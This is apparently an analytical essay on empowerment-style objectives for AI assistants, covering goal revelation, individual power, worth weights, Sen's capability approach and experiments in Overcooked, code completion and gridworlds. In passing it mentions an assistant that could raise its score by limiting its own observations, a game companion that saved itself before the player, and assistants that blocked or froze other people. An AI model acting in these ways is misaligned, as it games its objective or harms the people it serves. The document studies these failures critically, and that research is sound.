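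Goal revelation can't exceed effective empowerment because a person's goal affects the world only through her actions. Her wish for the left lamp makes no difference until she presses something. The argument needs some care because people also react to events they didn't influence. If a spectator smiles when a roulette ball lands on her favourite number, the smile depends on both her wish and the result, but it did not move the ball. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use a measure from the information theorist James Massey that counts only information passing from actions to later states. Effective empowerment is larger than goal revelation when a person's actions vary for reasons unrelated to her goal, such as whims, experiments and slips. If she has one fixed plan for each goal, the two are equal.

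The last step holds by definition, because empowerment is the most that effective empowerment could be under any behaviour.

A robot that raises individual power therefore raises the minimum for goal revelation, which reaches log₂ *N* when the person is certain to attain any goal she might have. More goal revelation does not imply more power, because a person's actions can reveal her goal even if she never attains it. She can also have a great deal of empowerment while her actions reveal nothing about her goal.

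### Seven switches and four locked doors

We can picture the first case as a hall with four rooms leading off it and a board of seven switches on the wall. A woman in the hall wants to enter one of the rooms. At each of three steps, she can try a door, flip a switch or wait, and once she enters a room she stays there. The robot can either lock the doors and make the switches work, or unlock the doors and disable the switches.

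When the switches work, she has eight distinguishable options at each of the three steps, because she can flip any one of the seven switches or leave them all alone. That gives 8³ = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. When the doors work, she can enter any one of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall. That gives 13 possible paths, or 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised her empowerment would lock the doors.

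| | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of entering the room she wants | 0% | 100% |

In the middle rows, we assume that she goes straight for the room she wants. If the doors are locked, she tries a handle and the door doesn't open, so the same thing happens whichever room she wanted.

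Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the useless board scores higher whenever it has more switches than there are goals, and that its lead grows without limit as switches or steps are added. Often far fewer switches are enough. Over five steps, a single switch allows 2⁵ = 32 paths, while the four doors allow 21. The seven-switch board also scores higher when only the last state is counted, as Klyubin and colleagues did in 2005. In three steps, she can leave the switches in any of 64 arrangements, which gives 6 bits, while the doors allow only five final positions, or 2.32 bits.

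Effective empowerment ranks the two settings correctly in the table, but only because the woman ignores the board. If she started flipping switches at random, her effective empowerment could rise to 9 bits, and a robot that maximised it would then have a reason to keep the doors locked. She might also use the switches to signal which room she wants, which would raise goal revelation to at most 2 bits but leave her in the hall.

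Empowerment gives the wrong result here because it doesn't take goals into account, and there are usually many more things to control than anyone wants to control. The error doesn't depend on the worth of the rooms, since all four may be equally good. Individual power avoids the error because its goal family includes the four rooms but no arrangement of the switches.

However, someone has to choose that goal family. Heitzig and Potham's alternative, which makes every possible state a goal, would repeat the mistake. If we ignore delay, the woman could attain 64 goals with certainty when the switches work and five when the doors work, so her individual power would also be 6 bits with the switches and 2.32 bits with the doors. The measure improves on empowerment only if its designer knows that nobody cares how the switches are set. The designer therefore needs to know something about what people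 might want, but doesn't need to judge which of their wants are best.

*Concepts and Measures of Agency* (Alkire, 2008) gives an everyday example of the same gap. Two people own the same amount of land and the same tools. One hopes to farm until she dies, and the other would rather play the guitar in the city but stays because of ageing parents. A survey that measured what each can do by the tools they own would find them equal, although only the first can do the work she wants.

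### Crossed wires

Goal revelation has a fault too. Suppose the box with two lamps now lights the button's lamp nine times in ten and otherwise lights neither. When a lamp lights, the observer knows which one the woman wanted, and when neither does, he learns nothing, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now someone crosses the wires, and the woman doesn't notice. When she wants the left lamp she presses the left button as before, and nine times in ten the right lamp lights. An observer who knows about the wires learns exactly as much as he did before, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. Empowerment and effective empowerment are 0.9 bits before and after, too. But her chance of getting the lamp she wants has fallen from 90% to zero, and the floor has fallen from 0.53 bits to zero with it. (The floor was below 0.9 in the first place because it uses only her success rate, and so has to allow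 for boxes whose failures look like successes at the other goal.)

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that if swapping outcomes does not change a measure, even the highest score on it does not guarantee that people can attain anything. They note that Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan had already seen a version of this problem in devices that help people control a computer. Randomly reassigning the keys does not change how much information each command gives about the next state. Reddy, Levine and Dragan dealt with this by assuming that people's commands become more erratic when a device is unintuitive. A measure based on attainment detects the problem without that assumption.

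The example depends on the woman not realizing that the wires are crossed. Once she learns to press the other button, she gets the lamp she wants 90% of the time again, and the crossed wires do her no harm. Mistakes like this are most serious where people can't learn from the result in time. For example, a pension form with its "opt in" and "opt out" boxes swapped might mislead someone for thirty years.

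As with the switches, the problem is that empowerment ignores goals. Valued freedom requires each wish to lead to the outcome the person wished for, not merely to a different outcome from other wishes.

### Reading people's power from records

Real goals often overlap, so one course of events satisfies several. For these cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another minimum for goal revelation, based on how often users attain the goal they are pursuing compared with how often they would satisfy a goal picked at random. A company could estimate this minimum from its records if it knew what its users were trying to do.

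Suppose an online service recognises ten possible goals, users attain the goal they want 80% of the time, and an average session satisfies two of the ten, so a goal picked at random has a 20% chance of being satisfied. The minimum is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.8), or 1.2 bits. If the success rate fell to 20%, users would do no better than chance and the minimum would be zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring this minimum for signs of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control to AI systems through many small changes that each look harmless.

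The number is misleading on its own. If users never achieved the goal they were pursuing but still achieved two others, the number would still be 0.32 bits, because failing every time is also informative. Anyone who tracks it must check that users succeed more often than they would by chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against rewarding a system for a high score, since that would corrupt the measurement.

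### How often do the measures disagree?

The switches and crossed wires are designed to make the measures conflict, so they don't show how often that happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve her current goal.

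The four quantities were in the predicted order in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits, and the floor was 0.274 bits. An observer could have learned at most 2.32 bits about which of the five goals the agent had. Most of what the observer missed, about 1.69 bits, was due to chance. Another 0.14 bits were lost because two goals called for the same action in a third of the states.

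The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The state with the most goal revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%. Two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so this agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests. On average, the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment. Across all pairs of states, empowerment gave the same order as goal revelation about 88% of the time, and the same order as the floor about 79% of the time.

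Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that these figures come from a setting that favours agreement. Every outcome was somebody's possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and there were no crossed wires. Adding useless switches or crossed wires could eliminate the agreement. Each episode also lasted a single step, so pointless paths couldn't multiply as they do on the board. Agreement also fell as the environments grew. The simulation is good evidence that the measures differ even in easy conditions, but it doesn't show how often they would conflict in a home or an office, where people could control many things they don't care about.

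### Living free of malaria

Sen also thinks people can gain freedom without gaining control, which puts his idea of freedom in conflict with empowerment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that wiping out malaria in a region enhances the capability of the people who live there. Eradication doesn't give them more options, since they lose the "option" of living in a malarial area.

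Suppose luck alone determines whether a villager catches malaria. Her actions carry no information about whether she falls ill, so she has no empowerment in this respect. After a government programme eradicates the disease, she escapes it whatever she does, so her empowerment is still zero. If she had been able to protect herself completely with a bed net before the programme, eradication would reduce her empowerment from 1 bit to 0, because she would lose the power to catch malaria. Individual power would fall by the same amount if the goal family contained one goal of staying well and one of falling ill.

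This conflict will often be hidden in practice, because good health helps people do so many other things that the programme would probably raise the villager's empowerment over a long enough horizon. But Sen also counts escaping the disease itself as part of living as one has reason to want.

The example relies on a distinction that Sen drew in the Dewey Lectures. As Alkire explains it, people have control when they make the choices and direct the procedure themselves, whether or not they get the result they want. They have effective power when results come about "in line with what we would have chosen and because of it", whoever produces them. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit 2001) discusses Sen's example of an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because they know she would refuse it, although they believe it would improve her chances. Sen thinks this serves her liberty,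 even though she has no control over the decision.

The patient has no empowerment while she is unconscious, because she can't act. But an observer who saw which treatment the doctors gave could infer what she wanted, so goal revelation is positive. It therefore exceeds her empowerment, which is the reverse of the order that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved. Their proof is still valid, because it assumes that a person's goal affects the world only through her own actions, and here the goal also affects it through doctors who know her wishes.

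Much of what governments do for people has this form. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) credits public provision with giving people more freedom to live long. Sri Lanka introduced free or subsidised food in 1942 and greatly expanded its medical services that decade, partly to fight malaria. Its death rate fell from 20.6 per thousand in 1940 to 12.6 in 1950. By 1984, life expectancy was 70 years in Sri Lanka and 54 in South Africa, where average income was more than six times as high.

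It is less clear that the malaria case passes Sen's own test. Pettit argues, with Sen's agreement, that someone is free to choose between two things only if she would get whichever she preferred. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. A villager who preferred the old conditions would not get them back, so her individual preference doesn't determine the outcome. One reply, which Alkire also finds in the Dewey Lectures, is that effective power over some things belongs to groups and depends on what nearly everyone in them would choose. That reply fits a programme that voters asked for and could stop better than one that officials would have carried out whatever the villagers thought.

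Sen has a further reply for cases where the benefit is a longer life. People can always end their lives early but can't always survive a life-threatening illness, so good medical care adds a possibility without taking one away. This argument applies better to medical care than to mosquito control.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen would say that the villager in the malaria case is better off because she is healthy, and that there is no need to call the improvement freedom. He complained that Sen's language of capability gives an "athletic" picture of people, in which they flourish only through their own choices and efforts. Pettit answers that Sen never required the effort, since a person's preferences can govern what happens while other people do all the work. Empowerment leaves out the villager's benefit whether or not it counts as freedom, because it measures only control.

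Pettit adds the condition that a person's preferences must not count only because someone powerful happens to be kind. If the villagers stay healthy because a landowner pays for the programme, and he may stop whenever he likes, they are lucky rather than free. Empowerment can also fail to reflect this dependence, because it takes everyone else's behaviour as given, including the robot's. A person with an obliging master may therefore score highly, although the score would fall sharply if the master changed his mind. A longer horizon would help only if the model predicted that change.

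A measure that counts the villager's escape from malaria as a gain for her must count what happens in accordance with people's choices, including choices they would make if asked. A designer would need to know that the villagers would choose to be rid of the disease, but not how much being rid of it matters to them compared with everything else in their lives.

### Having a child

Some of the things people value most leave them with fewer options. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train AI assistants to increase people's effective empowerment, and name this conflict as perhaps the main risk of doing so. In their example, a family that decides to have a child then has far fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant trained this way might therefore hinder the family from having a child they want.

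Suppose a couple could visit any of 16 places without a child but only four with one. If we count only holidays, having a child reduces their empowerment from 4 bits to 2. Adding parenthood to the goal family, the kind of remedy that worked for the locked doors, doesn't solve the problem. Parents can then attain five goals, for 2.32 bits of individual power, while a childless couple who can no longer have children can attain 16, for 4 bits. If we ignore delay, a childless couple who could still have a child do best, with 17 goals and 4.09 bits. A robot following this measure would therefore favor people staying able to have children for as long as possible without ever having any.

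The robot's model includes parenthood as a possible goal and represents exactly how attainable it is. The robot's mistake is to count parenthood the same as a trip to one more seaside town. To correct this, someone has to weight parenthood by its worth. If each holiday has a weight of 1 and parenthood a weight of *w*, the parents score higher than the couple who can no longer have children when 4 + *w* exceeds 16, so *w* must be greater than 12.

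Even a very large weight leaves part of the problem unsolved. The couple who could still have a child also get credit for parenthood, so their total is 16 + *w*, always more than 4 + *w*. Only the penalty for delay, or the prospect of losing the option with age, gives the robot a reason to favour their having the child. A robot whose objective values only options will tend to advise people to keep them. To avoid that, the objective would have to give extra importance to the life a person actually leads, as Sen did in his example of the four styles of life. Some commitments are also valuable partly because they close options, since a promise that its maker could drop at any time without penalty would be worth little to the person who received it.

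The robot would still need worth weights even if it could estimate what this particular couple want. If it knew they had been planning for a child for years, it would stop counting lost holidays against having one. But it would know only what they want, and it might be just as sure that one of them wants a cigarette. In a passage of the Dewey Lectures that Alkire quotes, Sen denies that whatever appeals to a person must count towards that person's agency freedom, and asks for a "careful assessment of aims". The couple can make that assessment themselves. A worth weight on parenthood could record how much they think it matters after reflection, and the robot would not need a view about whether people should have children.

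Weights of this kind are needed only in the case of the child, where the designer has to say how much one part of a life counts against another. They would not fix the cases of the hall doors and the crossed wires. If a designer gave one room ten times the weight of another, neither room would count towards empowerment even then, and an assistant that maximised goal revelation would still accept a box that lit the wrong lamp. To fix those failures, the designer needs a measure of whether people can attain their goals, and in the malaria case the measure must include what other people do on their behalf.

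## What is the case for an AI assistant that ignores worth, and how have such assistants performed?

Several researchers have proposed or built AI assistants that try to increase people's influence over the future without estimating what people want or judging what is good for them. They argue that relying on an account of people's goals or values is riskier. They also know that their approach leaves something out. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is the source of the example of the family who want a child, though its method ignores worth.

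### Why leave people's goals out?

The usual way to build an assistant is to estimate a person's goals from her behaviour and then help her reach them. Myers and colleagues object that people often act against their own goals, may not know them, and change their minds. An assistant whose estimate is slightly wrong can do serious harm, because it works hard towards something the person doesn't want.

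Suppose an assistant can guess which function a programmer needs and write all of it. A right guess saves her ten minutes, and a wrong one wastes thirty. It could instead write only the opening lines that any version would need, which saves four minutes either way. Guessing saves more time on average only if the assistant is more than 85% sure. If a wrong guess wastes five hours, it has to be more than 98% sure.

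Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, worry instead that values are hard to put into words. In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani argued that robots understood language too poorly to apply such laws, and that even perfect understanding wouldn't make the laws unambiguous, since people still go to court over what counts as harm. Robots' poor understanding of language is largely no longer a problem, but the ambiguity remains. They proposed that robots calculate a quantity, empowerment, instead of following such laws.

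Another worry is value lock-in. If designers build their values into powerful, long-lasting systems, later generations may be unable to change those values. A designer in 1850 assigning worth to each of a woman's options would probably have given engineering very little weight. Cannell (2022), in the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that the values that differ most from a desire for power and options are also the most likely to drift, so locking them in or stating them wrongly could be disastrous. Cannell is thinking of a very distant future, in which people may no longer have biological bodies.

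Cannell's main argument is that options are useful for most goals. It rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as wealth, health and knowledge. An AI system that gives people these means would help nearly everyone, whatever their goals, without needing a detailed model of human values. Carter used the same idea about money to defend neutrality.

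Some of these arguments support ignoring worth better than others. The difficulty of reading a person's mind is a good reason not to guess at her goals, but using a list like Nussbaum's doesn't require guessing at them. Value lock-in counts against fixed weights, and to some extent against neutral measures too, since someone has to choose which states or goals they cover. Instrumental convergence explains why means are valuable to people with different ends, but not which ends are valuable.

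A reader developed this last point in a reply to Cannell's essay, arguing that an AI system that sought to empower someone would aim to have her gather resources and never spend them, and to have her want this too. In the reader's view, the system would have no particular reason to preserve her own values if different ones made her more powerful. The reader added that the values Cannell expects to drift are the ones that determine whether the future is good.

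Cannell accepted that a concern for the long term favours saving over spending, but suggested that the system could discount the future at about the rate people do. It could also rely on learned human values for the short term and on empowerment for the long term. Cannell also argued that a very capable system would find it easier to create wealth for people directly than to change their minds. That may be true, but it protects people's values only as long as changing them is inefficient. The suggestion about learned values is a larger concession, because the system would then need a model of what people value.

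The essay's title also includes the word "almost". Cannell regards sexual attraction as the main human drive that doesn't reduce to empowerment, and accepts that an AI system that empowered only a few particular people might try to end reproduction.

### Robots, lasers and the choice of sensors

Salge and Polani tested their proposal in simple simulations. Their robot considers a person's empowerment, which is meant to protect her, and its own, which is meant to keep it working. It also considers how much information her actions can carry to its sensors, so that it stays where she can affect it.

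In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but does not damage the robot. If she is close enough to get past the beam, her empowerment is highest when the robot blocks it so she can pass. Otherwise, the robot has no reason to block a laser that isn't in her way. Positions right beside her score low because the robot would obstruct her. The robot needs no specific rules about lasers or keeping its distance.

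Salge had also helped to build a similar companion character for a computer game, which shot enemies that threatened the player. But its objective added the player's empowerment to its own, and when enemies threatened both of them, it saved itself first while the player took minor damage. Salge and Polani think the player might have agreed with that choice, because keeping the companion alive was worth a small injury. They do not settle how a robot should weigh such quantities against each other, though they expect one bit of human empowerment to matter more than one bit of influence over the robot.

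They also acknowledge the limits of a short planning horizon. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead might stop a bullet or keep someone from falling into a pit, but it would see a restriction whose benefits come only years later, such as an environmental law, only as a loss of freedom. They offer their proposal as a guide to how a robot should behave while it carries out some other task, and don't claim that it is a complete ethics.

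Although the empowerment formula contains no weights, the designer still judges which abilities matter when choosing which sensors to include in the model. If the model records only a person's position, the robot will protect only her ability to move about. Salge and Polani suggest limiting a robot's own sensors to those associated with "capabilities worth preserving", and note that the choice of human sensors determines which human abilities the robot protects.

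### From random moves to learned influence

The first assistants of this kind used rough estimates of empowerment. In *AvE* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues simulated a person taking random sequences of actions and measured how much the final states varied, as Myers and colleagues explain. The assistant then acted to increase that variation. In the main test, a simulated person had to reach a goal on a small grid while the assistant moved blocks out of the way.

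Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues built an assistant that tried to increase the number of states another agent could reach. According to Cannell, the assistant opened a door for the other agent without any information about that agent's goal. When it planned far enough ahead, it stood aside so that the agent could collect a large reward at the end of a tunnel, but when it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent inside a tunnel has few places to go. An assistant can therefore behave paternalistically even if its objective includes nothing about what is good for the person it assists.

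Myers and colleagues chose to increase effective empowerment, the influence that a person's actions have under her actual behaviour. Calculating it directly would require a model of how she behaves and how the world responds. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), instead trains neural networks to estimate how likely a given later state is, both with and without taking the person's current action into account. The networks learn by distinguishing between states that actually followed and states taken from other moments.

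Suppose a cook turns left and is later standing at the stove. If knowing that she turned left quadruples the probability of that outcome, her action carried log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about it. Her effective empowerment is the average of this quantity over many actions and outcomes. The assistant receives an estimate of this average as a reward at each step, and learns by trial and error to create situations in which her actions make more difference. A version that considered only the immediate reward did far worse because it had no reason to prepare for later steps.

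The method requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, which is easy in a game but may be hard in a house. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might improve its score that way without helping anyone.

### What the theorem assumes about worth

More influence is useful to people only if it helps them get what they want. Myers and colleagues describe what a person wants by a reward function, which gives each state a number. Let *J* be the average reward over all the reward functions a person might have, *E* her effective empowerment added up over time, and β a measure of how accurately she chooses. They prove that, when the horizon is long enough,

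√*E* ≤ (β/*e*) *J*

where *e* is about 2.718. In other words, the average reward is at least (*e*/β)√*E*. If β is 5 and *E* is 0.25 in natural units (about 0.36 bits), the average reward is at least 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling this minimum requires four times as much effective empowerment.

The proof has two main steps. First, in the very long run, the influence of a person's present action can't exceed what the action reveals about her reward function, which will go on guiding her behaviour. Second, her actions can reveal a lot about her reward function only if some of them serve it much better than others, which means she has a lot of reward to gain. Effective empowerment therefore can't be high when the average reward is very low.

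The theorem guarantees only a minimum average reward. An assistant could raise effective empowerment while the actual average fell, as long as the average stayed above that minimum. The guarantee also weakens as people choose more accurately, because a larger β lowers the minimum.

The case depends on two assumptions. The first is that a person could reach any state given enough time, which leaves out death and other irreversible losses. The second is that all reward functions are equally likely, where each function divides the same fixed total of reward among the states.

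Before the assistant has seen the person do anything, each state has the same expected reward. For example, the assistant considers her as likely to want a kitchen full of gas as an ordinary one. Economists arrive at counting options by similar reasoning when they allow every preference ordering and treat them all as equally likely.

The assumption that every state has the same expected reward could, Myers and colleagues suggest, describe uncertainty about one person, the skills that person might practise, or a population with different aims. It doesn't credibly describe any human population, since hardly anyone wants a kitchen full of gas. It is also a judgement about worth, though it looks neutral. The paper's appendix notes that the argument can be adapted to other assumptions, but then needs a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want, and someone would have to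 decide which states those are.

### Cooking with a simulated partner

Myers and colleagues tested ESR in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human play took the human's part, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. They compared ESR with Du and colleagues' method, with an assistant that tried to infer the reward function, and with one that moved at random. The average scores were:

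| Kitchen layout | ESR | Inferring rewards | AvE | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in all three kitchens. The assistant that inferred rewards was a weak baseline, doing about as well as random moves in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third. The results show that one way of inferring goals failed here, but not how ESR would compare with an assistant that had inferred the goal correctly.

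On the grid with two blocks, ESR matched Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. On harder versions, with up to ten blocks, ESR did much better, while the older method did worse than random moves.

In one kitchen, the ESR assistant waited until the human had put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was already nearly full. An assistant designed to make soup as quickly as possible might have finished the fuller pot. The ESR assistant followed the human's lead because it was rewarded for increasing the effect of the human's actions. This is good behaviour in a helper, provided that the human knows what she is doing.

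### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often begin a suggestion well, then continue into code that doesn't match what the programmer wants. If she accepts the long block, she has to spend time repairing it.

The Empower method trains an assistant to write the predictable part of a program and then stop. It cuts off a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the next piece of text, then of the next two pieces together, and so on. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.

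Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, each given the ones before. The running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.46. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. The language model is given only the code so far, not the problem the code is meant to solve, so the text it predicts with high probability would suit many different purposes.

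Predictability matters to effective empowerment because a fully predictable action carries no information. If a programmer was always going to close a bracket, typing it herself gives her no influence over the result. The uncertainty about her next action is therefore an upper limit on its effective empowerment, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that limit from a single example. Unpredictable text may also give her little influence, as when she picks one of a dozen names for a variable.

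Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 competitive programming problems, with a larger language model simulating the programmer. With Google's Gemma-3-27B as the programmer, 17% to 18% of the programs written with an Empower assistant passed every test, against 7% to 10% with the best alternative for each assistant model. With Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 22% to 28% against 17% to 20%, but in one of the three comparisons the gap was only about as large as the margin of error.

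The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on fixed lengths of text. In the detailed results, the improvement over such assistants ranges from 31% to 191%, so the abstract's figure is close to the best case.

Acceptance is a poor guide to usefulness in these results, because a short suggestion is easy to accept whether or not it helps. With the Llama programmer, an untrained assistant whose suggestions were limited to ten tokens had more of them accepted than Empower did, but fewer of the resulting programs worked.

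The human study had 18 participants. Each spent 25 minutes on one of two small Python problems without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One was an Empower assistant and the other was the same model without Empower training, limited to 20 pieces of text. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

Fourteen participants (78%) said they would rather use the Empower assistant. If people had no preference, a result at least that favourable would occur about 1.5% of the time. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Seventeen said they had to delete its work less often. In the logs, participants also deleted less with Empower, at 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion compared with 12.9 for the comparison assistant.

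Participants accepted 8.08% of the Empower assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31%. They preferred the Empower assistant, although they accepted fewer suggestions from it in total, roughly 17 per person compared with 21, because it made only about 208 suggestions per person while the other made about 333.

The most likely explanation is that participants liked having fewer and shorter interruptions, since the assistant's suggestions were also about half as long. A stopping rule based on predictability is one way to reduce interruptions, but the study doesn't show whether participants would have been as pleased with another way of making the assistant quieter. The threshold was far more permissive than in the simulations, about 6% instead of 80%, because people in a pilot study had tended to like that setting. The published results cover preferences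 and keystrokes, but not whether participants solved more problems.

### People the assistant is not helping

An assistant that increases one person's influence may reduce someone else's. A manager's scheduling assistant, for example, might keep the manager's week flexible by reserving all the good meeting rooms. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds. Each world was a five-by-five grid with boxes, walls, a user whom the assistant helped, and a bystander whom it did not. The user and the bystander each earned a point for reaching a goal, which then moved to another open square at random.

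Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted an environment as harmful if the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row below covers 100 randomly generated environments.

| What the assistant can do | Increasing the user's effective empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
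|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The overall range is therefore 27% to 96%, but only 27% to 56% for the goal-agnostic assistant. The difference between the objectives could be chance in the first two rows, but it is too large for that in the last two, where the goal-agnostic assistant did less harm.

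The widest gap appeared when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues think that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and stopped them. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's influence, so it had already allowed for those movements and gained less by stopping them. If this explanation is right, the other assistant's good behaviour came from a modelling choice unrelated to respect for bystanders.

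Giving the assistant more abilities did not always make matters worse. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes couldn't undo its own moves, and in one environment it ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

The percentages count any fall in the bystander's effective empowerment, so they measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much they lost. The baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which can help people by accident. In one environment, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. He counts as having lost influence because a random assistant would sometimes have freed him, even though he lost none compared with having no assistant.

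Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's effective empowerment to the user's. Among 106 layouts in which bystanders had been losing influence, this increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no clear difference in the rest. Users earned fewer points as a result. The experiment gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer about whom to favour. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining scores also requires a decision about how to weigh people, which would be needed even if everyone agreed on the worth of every option.

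### Did any of the options differ in worth?

In all these experiments, the researchers knew in advance what counted as success, so they could tell whether an assistant had helped. Success meant finished dishes for the cooks, code that passed the tests for the programmers, and reaching the goals for the figures on the grid. Yang and colleagues' grids come close to meeting the theorem's assumption by design. Every goal was worth one point and could appear on almost any open square, so an assistant makes no mistake there by treating all squares alike.

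The assistants also learned about people's aims from what people did, without being told them. In Overcooked, the simulated human imitated players who were trying to make soup. Most of its actions already served that purpose, so an assistant that amplified them helped to make soup. Empower learned from 4,138 programming problems with solutions written by a language model, which contain much information about what programmers normally want. Both methods leave worth out of their formulas but rely on behaviour or text that reflects somebody's judgement of it.

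This is a sensible way to learn what people are trying to do, and it helps to explain why the assistants were useful. But it also reintroduces the problem of adaptive preferences. Suppose a cook's first employer taught her never to touch the oven. Because she never uses it, her effective empowerment is the same whether or not it works. An assistant trained on that measure is not rewarded for repairing the oven, whereas one trained to increase empowerment or individual power would at least count what she could do with it.

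A related fault is that the Empower assistant chooses when to pause by how predictable the next text is, regardless of how much depends on it. In a program that decides who gets a loan, a line that uses the applicant's postcode may be so common that the assistant writes it without pausing, though that line could determine whether a whole neighbourhood can borrow money. The same assistant may stop to let the programmer choose a variable's name.

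None of these experiments made an assistant choose between many trivial options and one that mattered greatly. A direct test would ask it to free space on a woman's phone by deleting either fifty screenshots or the only recording of her late father's voice. The researchers would keep her past behaviour out of the training data, so that the assistant could not learn from it which she valued, and would ask her afterwards whether the assistant had chosen well.

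## How could an AI objective weight options by their worth?

Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair lives on the third floor of a building where the lift has broken down. A robot has time for one job. It can repair the lift, which would let her reach one of three places: a clinic on the ground floor, a library on the first or her sister's flat on the sixth. Or it can install a lamp that shines in any of 16 colours. Either job would work perfectly and at once, and we can ignore the options she would have either way, such as staying at home.

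If each place and each colour is one goal, her individual power is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits with the lift and log₂ 16 = 4 bits with the lamp. Empowerment gives the same two scores. A robot that maximised either measure would install the lamp, even one with only four colours.

The table compares these neutral scores with four designs that take the worth of options into account. The designs are made up for illustration, though each borrows from published work.

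| Objective | With the lift | With the lamp | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral individual power | 1.58 bits | 4 bits | Lamp |
| Individual power with worth weights (a colour counts a tenth as much as a place) | 1.58 bits | 0.68 bits | Lift |
| Empowerment over her location only | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | Lift |
| Neutral individual power, with a threshold for reaching the clinic | Meets the threshold | Misses the threshold | Lift |
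| Partial ranking (a colour counts between 0.05 and 0.25 of a place) | Total of 3 | Total between 0.8 and 4 | Unranked |

### A weight on each goal

The most direct change to Heitzig and Potham's formula multiplies each goal's term by a worth weight *w*(*g*):

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *w*(*g*) *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ

If each place has a weight of 1 and each colour a weight of *c*, the sum is 3 with the lift and 16*c* with the lamp. The lift gives the larger sum when *c* is below 3/16, or about 0.19.

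A worth weight works as an exchange rate. At a colour weight of 0.1, being certain of ten more colours counts as much as being certain of one more place. The rate also depends on where the weight appears in the formula. If the exponent ζ = 2 also applied to the weight, the lift would score higher at any colour weight below 0.43. Anyone who asks people for weights therefore has to know which formula the weights will go into.

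Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom excludes such weights, but most of their other axioms can stay. For example, power in separate parts of life still adds up, as long as the weight of a joint goal is the product of the weights of its parts. Reliability preference has to change, because making a trivial goal more certain and a vital one less certain no longer always increases power. Weighting the goals helps the man whose brother is dying. If arriving in time has a weight of *w* and arriving too late has a weight of 1, the unreliable trains give a sum of 0.25*w* + 0.25 and the closed railway gives 1, so the trains rank higher when *w* is above 3.

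Weighting each goal separately doesn't stop finely divided goals from distorting the total. At 0.1 each, 16 colours add up to 1.6, but a lamp with 160 shades would total 16 and easily outweigh the lift. A designer could avoid this by giving a single weight to choosing the colour of one's light and dividing it among the available colours.

A weight of zero removes a goal from the calculation. Zero seems right for a husband's ability to beat his wife, since the harm to her will lower her own score. Negative weights are awkward because they can bring the total to zero or below, where the logarithm is undefined.

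### Likely goals and worthy goals

Heitzig and Potham suggest a different change. The robot would start out ignorant of people's goals, form beliefs about them from what it observes, and replace the plain sum with an expected value:

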